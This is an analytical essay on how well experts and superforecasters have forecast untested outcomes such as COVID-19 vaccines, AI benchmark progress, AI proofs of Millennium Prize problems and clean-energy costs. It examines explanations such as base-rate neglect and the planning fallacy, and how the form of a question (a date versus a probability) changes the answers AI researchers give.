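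The most confident mistake came in October 2020, weeks before the first big results. McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, asked 16 experts how long each stage of testing would take and how likely each type of vaccine was to pass it. They used the answers to run thousands of computer simulations. A strict regulator approved a vaccine before the end of 2020 in less than 2% of the simulations, and by the end of April 2021 in 50%. They excluded emergency authorisations but counted conditional approvals, and the European Union granted a conditional approval on 21 December 2020.

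The 2% figure came from a model that added up the experts' judgements of the separate stages, so some of the error may come from the model. The forecasters McAndrew and colleagues questioned in July had less information, yet they had put the chance of an approval in 2020 at more than 10%, though they were allowed to count emergency authorisations.

Three groups of experts therefore made the same kind of error, but about a single event. If the virus had been as hard to vaccinate against as HIV, all three would have looked too optimistic. The pandemic shows that experts can expect a new technology much later than it arrives, but not how often they do.

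### A tournament with 172 questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) covers more topics. Its organisers wrote 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. According to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the 169 participants worked through four stages over four months of 2022. They forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

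By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four of them were about what AI systems would achieve, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has published the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
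| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were clearly not independent, since all of them depended on how fast language models improved. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about three chances in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about one in 500. If one surprise about language models produced all four, the chance could have been as high as the lowest figure in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The chance implied by each group's figures lies somewhere between those extremes. The superforecasters did badly even if the higher figure is right, but they made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

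The same two groups were too optimistic about clean technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

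On all six of these questions, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. To choose between them in 2022, a government would have had to know already which technologies were about to advance quickly, which is largely what it would have needed the forecasts for.

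The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. They easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

This is weaker evidence against the experts than it seems, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those. The rules are much less useful for an untested outcome. The no-change rule always predicts that something nobody has done will stay undone, so it is right every year until someone does it. Before a first success, there is usually no trend to extend either.

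The median of all the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance between an average participant and one in the top sixth. The median probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for that is weak, and it didn't beat the trend. Pooling didn't correct the AI forecasts, because most of the participants were wrong in the same direction.

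### Wind and solar power

People have tended to expect too little of wind and solar power, though they have been too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. In 2021 Ryan Wiser and colleagues reported in *Nature Energy* that the cost of wind power had fallen much faster since 2015 than experts had predicted in a survey that year. When they surveyed experts again in 2020, the new cost forecasts for 2050 were about half the old ones.

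Also in 2021, a study by Jing Meng and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* compared earlier forecasts of energy costs with the actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from statistical models that extend past cost trends. Both kinds underestimated progress for almost every technology, but the models did better overall. Extending the trend was also hard to beat in the tournament.

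Wind turbines and solar panels already worked and sold in large numbers when the experts made these forecasts, so the experts only had to predict how cheap they would get. Capturing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale was much closer to an untested outcome. This difference may partly explain why the errors run in opposite directions.

### Forecasts of AI since 2024

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT. Later forecasters had much more evidence, but most of their forecasts were still too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who heard these leaders promise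 something within six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and on which Todd sits. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

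| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of research-style mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 (median LEAP expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median LEAP expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
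| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The errors vary widely in size. Being a few months off on the revenue of two companies is a small error for a business forecast. The FrontierMath forecast was off by more than three years on a question that looked only five years ahead.

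The programming result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* is weaker than it looks. A reader pointed out in a comment under the article that the hard set had only 15 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model reached 33% by solving five of them. Earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three, so the real improvement may have been smaller than the jump in the best score. Still, the experts were forecasting the best score by any model, so their forecast for 2026 has already proved too low, and their forecast for 2030 came true about five years early.

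Todd's own forecasts for both of these tests were higher than most but still too low. He expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. But his median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 was too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. So the forecasters were too pessimistic mainly about what AI systems could do, and much less about their effects on the economy.

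Todd is scoring his own forecasts and those of people he disagrees with, and he chose which ones to discuss. Other scorers have judged forecasters less harshly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that most median forecasts of test scores for the end of 2025 were close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. Only the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was far off, at 20 percentage points too low.

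Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, has AI systems becoming superintelligent within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, two members of the group behind the scenario, compares it with what happened. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario had AI systems solving 85% of the problems in a software test called SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Forecasters in a survey also predicted too high a score, 88% for the end of the year against an actual 81%.

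Forecasts for a single year ahead had modest errors, and a few were too high, so "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong a claim for them. It fits the forecasts for 2030 much better. Several of those came true within the first year or two of a five-year period, so they must have been too low.

However, the table records one broad surprise several times. According to Todd, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who guessed that it wouldn't therefore gave estimates that were too low for mathematics, programming and task length. Counting each miss separately would exaggerate how much we have learned about the forecasters, just as it would with the ten treatments that share a mechanism.

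### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous mathematical problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them. In August and September of that year, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the others by each of three dates.

| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
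|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle half of the experts | – | 10% to 50% | 30% to 81% |
| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | 2% | 40% | 80% |

Superforecasters and members of the public gave answers similar to the experts'. Those who gave low forecasts argued that AI could apply known techniques but could not produce the new ideas these problems needed. They also pointed to the base rate of one solution in 25 years.

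A year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven. An internal OpenAI system had proved that, in the standard equations for fluid flow, a smooth motion can break down in finite time. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous of the seven problems, followed on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude model, released a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that the steps were valid.

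By the panel's own rules, the 10% for 2027 will probably turn out to have been too high, even though it seems much too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. Clay requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so a proof from late 2026 can't qualify before late 2028. For the Riemann hypothesis, the two years may not even have started, because Alpöge released computer code instead of a conventional paper.

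Mayland gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030 because he had read the rules. Todd had given 7% for the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". But if that was his answer to the panel's question, his Brier score will be 0.005, which is nearly perfect.

Even the answer to the 2030 question is uncertain. The Poincaré conjecture was the one problem solved before AI, and more than seven years passed between publication of the proof and the award. At that speed the institute would recognise the 2026 proofs in about 2033. Someone who gave 10% for 2030 would then score better than someone who gave 50%, although the second person understood the prospects of AI mathematics far better.

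The experts' 10% probably mixes two beliefs. Some mentioned the two-year wait, and anyone who took it seriously should have answered close to zero for 2027. The others must have been thinking mainly of the mathematics. If they put the chance of a proof by the end of 2027 at between 10% and 20%, an event they thought unlikely happened within about a year. That counts against them, but no more than any other single event with that probability would.

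Success in 2026 is consistent with the 60% forecast for 2040, since experts who gave that figure thought success by then was more likely than not. Once the Clay Institute accepts either proof, the forecast will earn a respectable Brier score of 0.16. The only possible criticism is that these experts put too little of the 60% on the first few years, which the figure alone doesn't show.

An older forecast is harder to defend. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium problem. Todd reports that their median was about 2054. If the chance were the same every year, a median 30 years away would imply a little over 2% a year. The typical researcher therefore gave something like a 4% chance that it would happen by September 2026, and it did.

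Metaculus forecasters, like the researchers, expected a long wait. Their median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which opened that October, was December 2035. Only 17 people had made forecasts, and the question is stricter than the panel's. The AI must work independently, so a proof found by a mathematician working with Claude wouldn't count, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result.

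### Longer ranges, and famous mistakes

Most of these forecasts looked between a few months and five years ahead. A slightly longer test comes from a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers about six years later and concluded that, overall, the researchers had got the pace of progress "just right", although ChatGPT had appeared by then and journalists were calling it shocking.

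Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that most experts were surprised by the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023. Both verdicts can be correct, because a group can predict essay writing too late and laundry folding too early. When the forecasts were checked, AI could write a high-school essay but still couldn't fold laundry or beat people at the video game *Angry Birds*. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over 32 milestones, so anyone interested in one particular technology needs to see the errors item by item.

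People who want to show that experts lack imagination usually cite famous wrong predictions. Two recent dismissals of AI's prospects in mathematics looked foolish within 15 months. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems. A month later, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

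Lists of inventions that experts wrongly dismissed are almost worthless as evidence, because people compile them by looking for mistakes. Suppose that perfectly calibrated experts give each of 1,000 proposed inventions a 5% chance of working. About 50 will work. A book that covered those 50 and left out the other 950 would make the experts look far too pessimistic, even though their estimates were perfectly calibrated.

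Lists of visionaries have the same fault. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half. A different company solved one 20 months later, so the remark now looks prophetic. Several members of the LEAP panel relied on it for their high forecasts. To judge whether that was wise, we would need all the similar predictions by heads of technology companies, including the forgotten ones.

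The studies in this section suffer from a weaker form of the problem. Researchers scored vaccine forecasts because the vaccines were a world event, and Todd revisited AI forecasts when AI was in the news for exceeding them. The tournament is the least affected, since its organisers fixed the questions in 2022 without knowing which would produce a surprise. The next batch of questions is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and the experts 9%.

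## Why do errors run high in some fields and low in others?

Investigators expected too much of their own clinical trials, while other experts expected too little of COVID-19 vaccines and AI. Neither optimism nor a lack of imagination explains both errors. A good explanation has to account for both and, ideally, let us predict which one to expect.

### Neglected base rates

Experts could make both kinds of error for the same reason. When they judge a treatment, they may focus on how impressive the evidence is and forget how often treatments of that kind succeed.

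Suppose a promising early result is three times as likely if a treatment works as if it doesn't. The correct probability that the treatment works still depends on the base rate. Calculating that probability means converting the base rate to odds, tripling them, and converting them back.

| Base rate | Odds before the result | Odds after the result | Correct probability | Error of an expert who says 75% |
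|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% | 50 points too high |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | none |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 92% | 17 points too low |

An expert who ignores base rates will find the result equally impressive in all three fields, and might well put the chance of success at 75% in each. She will seem too optimistic in a field where little works and too pessimistic in one where nearly everything does, even though her reasoning is the same.

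*A Case-Based Model of Probability and Pricing Judgments* (Brenner, Griffin and Koehler, 2012) found this pattern among business students in a simulated stock market. The students saw sales and cost figures for 100 companies, one at a time. For each company, they estimated the probability that its share price would rise, then learned whether it had. They earned money for accuracy. In one version of the market, prices rose for 30% of the companies and the students' average estimate was 37.5%. In another, prices rose for 70% and the average estimate was 56.5%.

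The students had noticed the base rates. When the researchers asked afterwards how many of the 100 prices had risen, the average answers were 34 and 76. But their estimates for individual companies moved only about a quarter as far as they should have. In a follow-up experiment, students who priced bets on 240 companies used the base rate no better at the end than at the beginning.

Some evidence suggests that professionals do the same. In 2002 Derek Koehler, Lyle Brenner and Dale Griffin examined judgements that experts had made on the job, and found that the probabilities were too high for rare outcomes and too low for common ones. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, studied judgements closer to forecasts of an untested outcome. Analysts at the Canadian Innovation Centre, which advises inventors for a fee, had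 graded 559 new product ideas from A to E. Only 60 of them (11%) reached the market.

The grades ranked the ideas very well. Of those with an A, 71% reached the market, compared with 24% of the Bs, 20% of the Cs, 4% of the Ds and 1% of the Es, which gives an AUC of 0.81. However, Åstebro and Koehler conclude that the analysts overestimated the chances of success, as people would if they neglected a low base rate.

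I'd trust the ranking more than the conclusion about calibration, because the analysts never gave probabilities.

 

Åstebro and Koehler counted an A, B or C as a prediction of success and derived probabilities from a statistical model of the grades. But a C meant that the inventor could go ahead and should expect modest returns, which is reasonable advice about an idea with a one-in-five chance of success. Before seeing any data, the senior analyst had expected fewer than 10% of the ideas to succeed commercially. Perhaps the analysts knew the base rate and failed to use it, like the students, or perhaps a C expressed less confidence in success than the researchers assumed.

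Experience seems to help a little, though nobody can get it with an untested outcome. *Experience and the base-rate fallacy* (Christensen-Szalanski and Beach, 1982) reports that people use a base rate once they have seen for themselves how it relates to the evidence, but not when they have experienced the base rate alone. *The Effect of On-the-Job Experience on Base-Rate Neglect* reports that medical workers with more years in the job ignored base rates less often, though the error was still common among them.

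The investigators' scored forecasts fit this explanation only partly. Closing on time was the rarest of their three outcomes and had the largest error, as expected if they neglected base rates. But full recruitment and positive results were about equally common. The investigators overestimated recruitment by more than twice as much as positive results, so something else must have made them more hopeful about it.

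Overestimation doesn't prove that doctors neglect base rates. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009) found that doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated their patients' chances of having pneumonia but appeared to use base rates correctly.

The oncologists' average forecast was close to the base rate, so their problem was overconfidence. The stock-market experiment suggests a reason for that too, since the students gave equally extreme estimates whether the company figures were good or poor predictors.

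### Forecasting one's own project

Recruitment and closing dates, unlike trial results, depend on the investigator's own plans. People tend to believe that their project will go as planned even when they know that most similar projects ran late. Benjamin and colleagues cite this tendency, known as the planning fallacy, to explain the investigators' forecasts of closing dates.

The experiments on the planning fallacy are good because the researchers could check when people actually finished. In Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, students close to finishing an honours thesis expected to need another 34 days on average but took 55. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

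In another of the experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of what they said concerned their plans, 3% possible problems, and 1% past problems.

Buehler and colleagues also tried to correct the error, using a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks.

| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss, in days |
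|---|---|---|---|
| Students, with no special instructions | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Students who first recalled similar assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Students who also worked out what those assignments implied for this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Other students, predicting for the first group | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

Remembering the past did not by itself reduce students' optimism. Their optimism disappeared only when they worked out a plausible way in which they would finish as late as usual. Their predictions were still as far off as before, but in both directions. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, found that having people describe a pessimistic scenario was not enough, because they disregarded it when making their prediction.

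The observers in the last row were too pessimistic. The two groups of medical experts differed in roughly the same way, since investigators were too optimistic about their own trials and outside oncologists were slightly too pessimistic about other people's. The similarity is only suggestive because the two groups forecast different trials.

A personal stake may also inflate forecasts of success, as distinct from forecasts of time. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or wishful*, asked 481 US lawyers to name a minimum goal for a case that was going to trial and to estimate their chance of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, but without estimates from uninvolved lawyers on the same cases, it is hard to say how much of that overconfidence came from representing a client.

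People can also be too optimistic about a technology in which they have no stake. The tournament's participants expected far too much of carbon capture plants, though most of them presumably had no part in building any. Vaccine researchers had professional reasons to believe in vaccines, yet they predicted that vaccines would arrive later than they did.

### A reference class that no longer fits

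Vaccine development is slow and usually fails. Pronker, Weenen and colleagues (2013), in *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified*, followed projects from 1998 to 2009 and found that an average vaccine took 10.7 years from the start of preclinical work. *Development of a TB vaccine trial site in Africa* gives the same figure and a 6% chance of reaching the market. If experts had neglected these base rates in 2020, we would expect their forecasts to have been too optimistic.

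Superforecasters may have relied too heavily on past development times when they forecast the arrival of a COVID-19 vaccine. In May 2020, they gave only a 5% chance that a vaccine would be approved and distributed on a large scale by April 2021. Their forecast rose to 70% by September and 98% by December. Saloni Dattani, then a PhD student in psychiatric genetics, wrote about these forecasts in UnHerd (2020) in the week that Britain approved its first COVID-19 vaccine. One of her "hunches" was that the superforecasters had started from the usual development times in "peacetime".

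Those times came from years when governments and companies put limited effort into most vaccines. In 2020 money was plentiful, researchers ran several phases of testing at once, and animal vaccines against other coronaviruses already existed. Most patients cleared the virus on their own, which suggested that a vaccine could help the immune system do so. Dattani points out that much of this was known in the spring.

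The size of the later revision also suggests that the 5% was too low. When a calibrated forecaster raises an estimate to 70%, the event should happen 70% of the time. Only 5% of the events she starts at 5% will happen, so at most one in 14 of those estimates can ever reach 70%. A rise that large is unusual but quite possible, and this was only one event.

However, the peacetime figures can't have dominated the experts' thinking. A vaccine that took 10.7 years from January 2020 would have arrived in late 2030. The experts whom Kane and colleagues surveyed in June 2020 expected one for the general public in the autumn of 2021, and *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas, Sanicas and colleagues, 2020) reports that experts were talking about 12 to 18 months. At most, the peacetime figures kept experts from shortening their forecasts by a few more months.

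It would also have been hard to pick a better reference class at the time. *Controlled Human Infections As a Tool to Reduce Uncertainty* puts average vaccine development times at 8 to 18.5 years and mentions two unusual cases, the fast Ebola vaccine and the very slow search for an HIV vaccine. A forecaster who used Ebola as the model in early 2020 would have been much closer to what had happened by December than one who used HIV. Forecasters who doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium problem faced the same difficulty. They relied on the record of one solution in 25 years, which human mathematicians had set without much help from AI.

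Using the base rate would have greatly improved the investigators' forecasts of closing dates but made the vaccine forecasts much worse. Its usefulness depends on whether the conditions that produced the old record still hold, and people can reasonably disagree about that until the outcome is known.

### Growth that speeds up

Experts who assume straight-line growth would underestimate any technology that grows exponentially, and their errors would get much worse the further ahead they forecast. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, it will reach 2 after one year and 32 after five. Someone who expects it to grow by 1 a year will be right after the first year but will expect only 6 after five.

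People underestimate exponential growth in experiments. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked participants to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

The AI forecasts also had modest errors for one year ahead and large ones for 2030, but many of them were about test scores, which can't grow exponentially for long because they stop at 100%. The length of task that AI can complete is a better example of exponential growth. Progress on that measure had recently sped up, so even someone who understood exponential growth perfectly would have guessed too low if they used the old doubling time.

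Forecasts of energy costs also cast doubt on the idea that experts err because they have poor intuitions about exponential change. Statistical models that extended past cost trends were more accurate than experts, as we would expect if experts assume linear progress. But the models also predicted too little progress, which poor intuition can't explain.

Carbon capture contradicts the explanation outright. The tournament's experts expected explosive growth in an industry that barely existed, and it didn't come.

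### Working in the laboratory and working in the world

A technique can work in a laboratory long before anyone uses it on a large scale, because deployment also takes funding, factories and permission. *Development and implementation of a potential coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) vaccine* notes that good ideas for vaccines often fail because of manufacturing or regulatory problems. If the technology, funding, factories and permission each have an independent 80% chance of being in place, the chance of having all four is 41%, but an expert who thinks mainly about the technology might put the chance of deployment at 80%.

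Experts might therefore underestimate what a technology can do and overestimate how fast it spreads. We can check this by sorting the earlier results into forecasts of capability and forecasts of adoption.

| Forecast | Capability or deployment | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on tests | Capability | Too pessimistic |
| Efficacy of COVID-19 vaccines | Capability | Too pessimistic |
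| Carbon dioxide captured from the air | Deployment | Too optimistic |
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | Deployment | Too optimistic |
| Date of a vaccine for the general public | Deployment | Too pessimistic |
| Cost of wind and solar power | Deployment | Too pessimistic |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Deployment | Slightly too pessimistic |

The best support comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where the same people were too pessimistic about AI test scores and too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. Differences in temperament between forecasters therefore can't explain why the errors ran in opposite directions.

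But three of the five deployment forecasts in the table were too pessimistic, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The vaccine date may not be a real exception. Forecasters also expected proof of efficacy and regulatory approval too late, so their error began before mass distribution. Wind and solar power are harder to explain away. It would be making up a new rule to fit the exceptions to say that deployment is slow only for technologies without existing factories, customers and subsidies, though that rule could be correct.

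### What experts gain by guessing high or low

People who need approval for a project have a reason to promise too much. Buehler and colleagues mention Jean Drapeau, the mayor of Montreal, who said that the 1976 Olympics "can no more have a deficit than a man can have a baby". The budget was $120 million, and the stadium's retractable roof alone cost that much and arrived 13 years late. Investigators seeking funds and AI companies seeking investors have a similar incentive. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, while most other forecasters were too pessimistic. But those leaders also knew more about their own unreleased systems, so their higher forecasts aren't clear evidence that they exaggerated to attract investors.

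Advisers to the public may have the opposite incentive. An official who promises a vaccine by Christmas and is wrong will get the blame, whereas few people complain if a vaccine comes early. Dattani's other hunch was that experts in 2020 were managing expectations and that superforecasters took their statements at face value.

Some of the evidence counts against caution as the explanation. An expert filling in a researcher's questionnaire has less reason for caution than an official at a press conference, but the experts in the survey still predicted dates about five months too late. Members of the public, who had no professional reputation to protect, gave dates nearly as late, although they may have got them from experts on television. To separate belief from caution, researchers would have to ask some experts for public forecasts and similar experts for private ones. None of the studies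 of vaccine forecasts did this.

Money has clearer effects. The economist Markus Brunnermeier and his co-authors reviewed existing experiments on the planning fallacy and found that paying people for accurate predictions reduced it, while paying them to finish quickly made it worse. An investigator is usually under pressure to finish quickly and earns nothing for an accurate forecast. But paying for accuracy does not always prevent errors, since the students in the simulated stock market were paid for it and still neglected base rates.

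### Explanations made before and after the fact

Base-rate neglect, the planning fallacy and the misjudgement of exponential growth all have experimental support, but most participants in those experiments were students doing short tasks. Only the planning fallacy closely matches a large error among the scored experts, made by investigators predicting when their own trials would close. The explanations based on ill-fitting reference classes, slow deployment and experts' fear of embarrassment were proposed after the fact. Each is plausible for the case that inspired it, but could have been reversed to explain the opposite outcome.

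Forecasts that nobody has scored yet could test whether experts generally overestimate deployment. The tournament's questions for 2030 include the cost of green hydrogen, the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, the share of electricity from wind and solar power, and the share of US economic output from software and information services. If experts do generally overestimate deployment, their forecasts should be too low for the cost of hydrogen and too high for the other three. A mixture of errors would suggest that the pattern in the 2024 results was a coincidence, or that it holds only for technologies that have yet to find a market.

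## Does it matter whether experts answer with a date, a percentage or odds?

An expert can express the same belief about an untested outcome as the year by which it will probably have happened, the percentage chance that it happens by a certain year, or odds such as 1 in 1,000. The form makes a large difference to the estimate, though it would make none if the expert had exact probabilities in mind. AI researchers who named dates expected the same event 17 years sooner than those who gave percentages. Members of the public who gave odds put the risk of human extinction several hundred thousand times lower than those who gave percentages.

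### One curve, two questions

Suppose an expert is estimating when surgeons will first manage a new kind of transplant. The probability that they have done it can only rise as the deadline gets later, because anything they do within 20 years they have also done within 30. Her probabilities therefore form a rising curve when plotted against time. A researcher can ask her for the probability by a given year (a fixed-year question) or for the year by which the probability reaches a given level (a fixed-probability question). The table shows an invented curve and the points on it that would answer each kind of question.

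| Years from now | Chance that it has happened | Question that asks for this point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Both |
| 20 | 30% | Fixed-year |
| 30 | 50% | Fixed-probability |
| 40 | 65% | Fixed-year |
| 80 | 90% | Fixed-probability |

Suppose an expert puts the chance of an outcome at 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 65% within 40 years. If she were asked instead when the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, she would answer 10, 30 and 80 years. Both sets of answers have to fit on one curve. She would contradict herself if she said that the chance reaches 50% after 30 years but gave only a 40% chance within 40 years.

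A group's median answers must also match in this way. Suppose the median answer for a 50% chance is 40 years. Then half the group thinks the event is at least 50% likely within 40 years, so the group's median probability for year 40 must also be 50%. (Averages don't have to match like this.) A researcher can therefore split a large group at random, ask each half one of the two questions and compare the medians. If they are far from matching, the question format caused the difference.

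### Surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, of whom 352 replied. Most of them estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist, meaning unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents named years and half gave probabilities. The questionnaire for a later round, from AI Impacts (2022), a research project that studies AI forecasts, shows how similar the two wordings were. One version reads "How many years until you expect" a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, and the other reads "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years.

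AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the medians for each half. In eight cases, the first half happened to name a year that the second half had also considered, so their answers can be compared directly.

| What machines could do | Years ahead | Chance, from those who named years | Chance, from those who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive trucks | 10 | 50% | 50% |
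| Drive trucks | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Sell in shops | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Perform surgery | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Perform surgery | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| Do AI research | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Do every occupation | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| Do every task | 40 | 50% | 30% |

Only the first row agrees. In the other seven, the people who gave probabilities thought the event less likely by that date, which amounts to expecting it later. About 100 people answered the questions on occupations, so each of those medians rests on roughly 50 answers and could easily be off by a fair amount. But chance would have produced some gaps in the other direction. (The difference between the last two rows comes from how the outcome was described, which is a separate effect.)

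Three later surveys found the same thing. The table shows how much sooner researchers expect machines to have a 50% chance of doing every task, or nearly every task, when the researchers answer with a year.

| Survey | Researchers who answered | Years to a 50% chance, from those who named years | Years to a 50% chance, from those who gave probabilities | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | – | – | 29% |
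| 2019 | 289 | – | – | 43% |
| 2022 | 461 | 29 | 46 | 37% |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 17 | 34 | 50% |

The percentages for 2016 and 2019 come from regressions that also adjust for factors such as where the researchers studied, so the four rows aren't exactly comparable. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, who ran the 2019 survey, put their figure at 57% in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), but that seems to be a mistake. Their coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale means that the dates were 57% as far away, or 43% sooner.

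They also ask anyone who cites the result to add that it would not survive a correction for testing many predictors at once. Such a correction guards against testing many possible influences and reporting one that was significant only by luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation here because the effect appeared in the 2016 survey and again in the next two. The 2022 figures come from Grace (2022).

The 2023 survey is the best of the four. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,778 researchers from six leading publication venues and gave each person one format for the whole survey, chosen at random with equal chances. Only 15% of the people they contacted took part, which could have distorted the dates. The low response rate is very unlikely to have created the gap between formats, because people were assigned a format after they had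 decided to take part.

With 2023 as the starting point, researchers who named years reached a 50% chance in 2040, and those who gave probabilities reached it in 2057. The survey gave the two halves equal weight and published a date of 2047. All three estimates are now outdated because the researchers gave them before three years of rapid progress. But if the survey had used only one format, newspaper headlines at the time could have given a date seven years earlier or ten years later.

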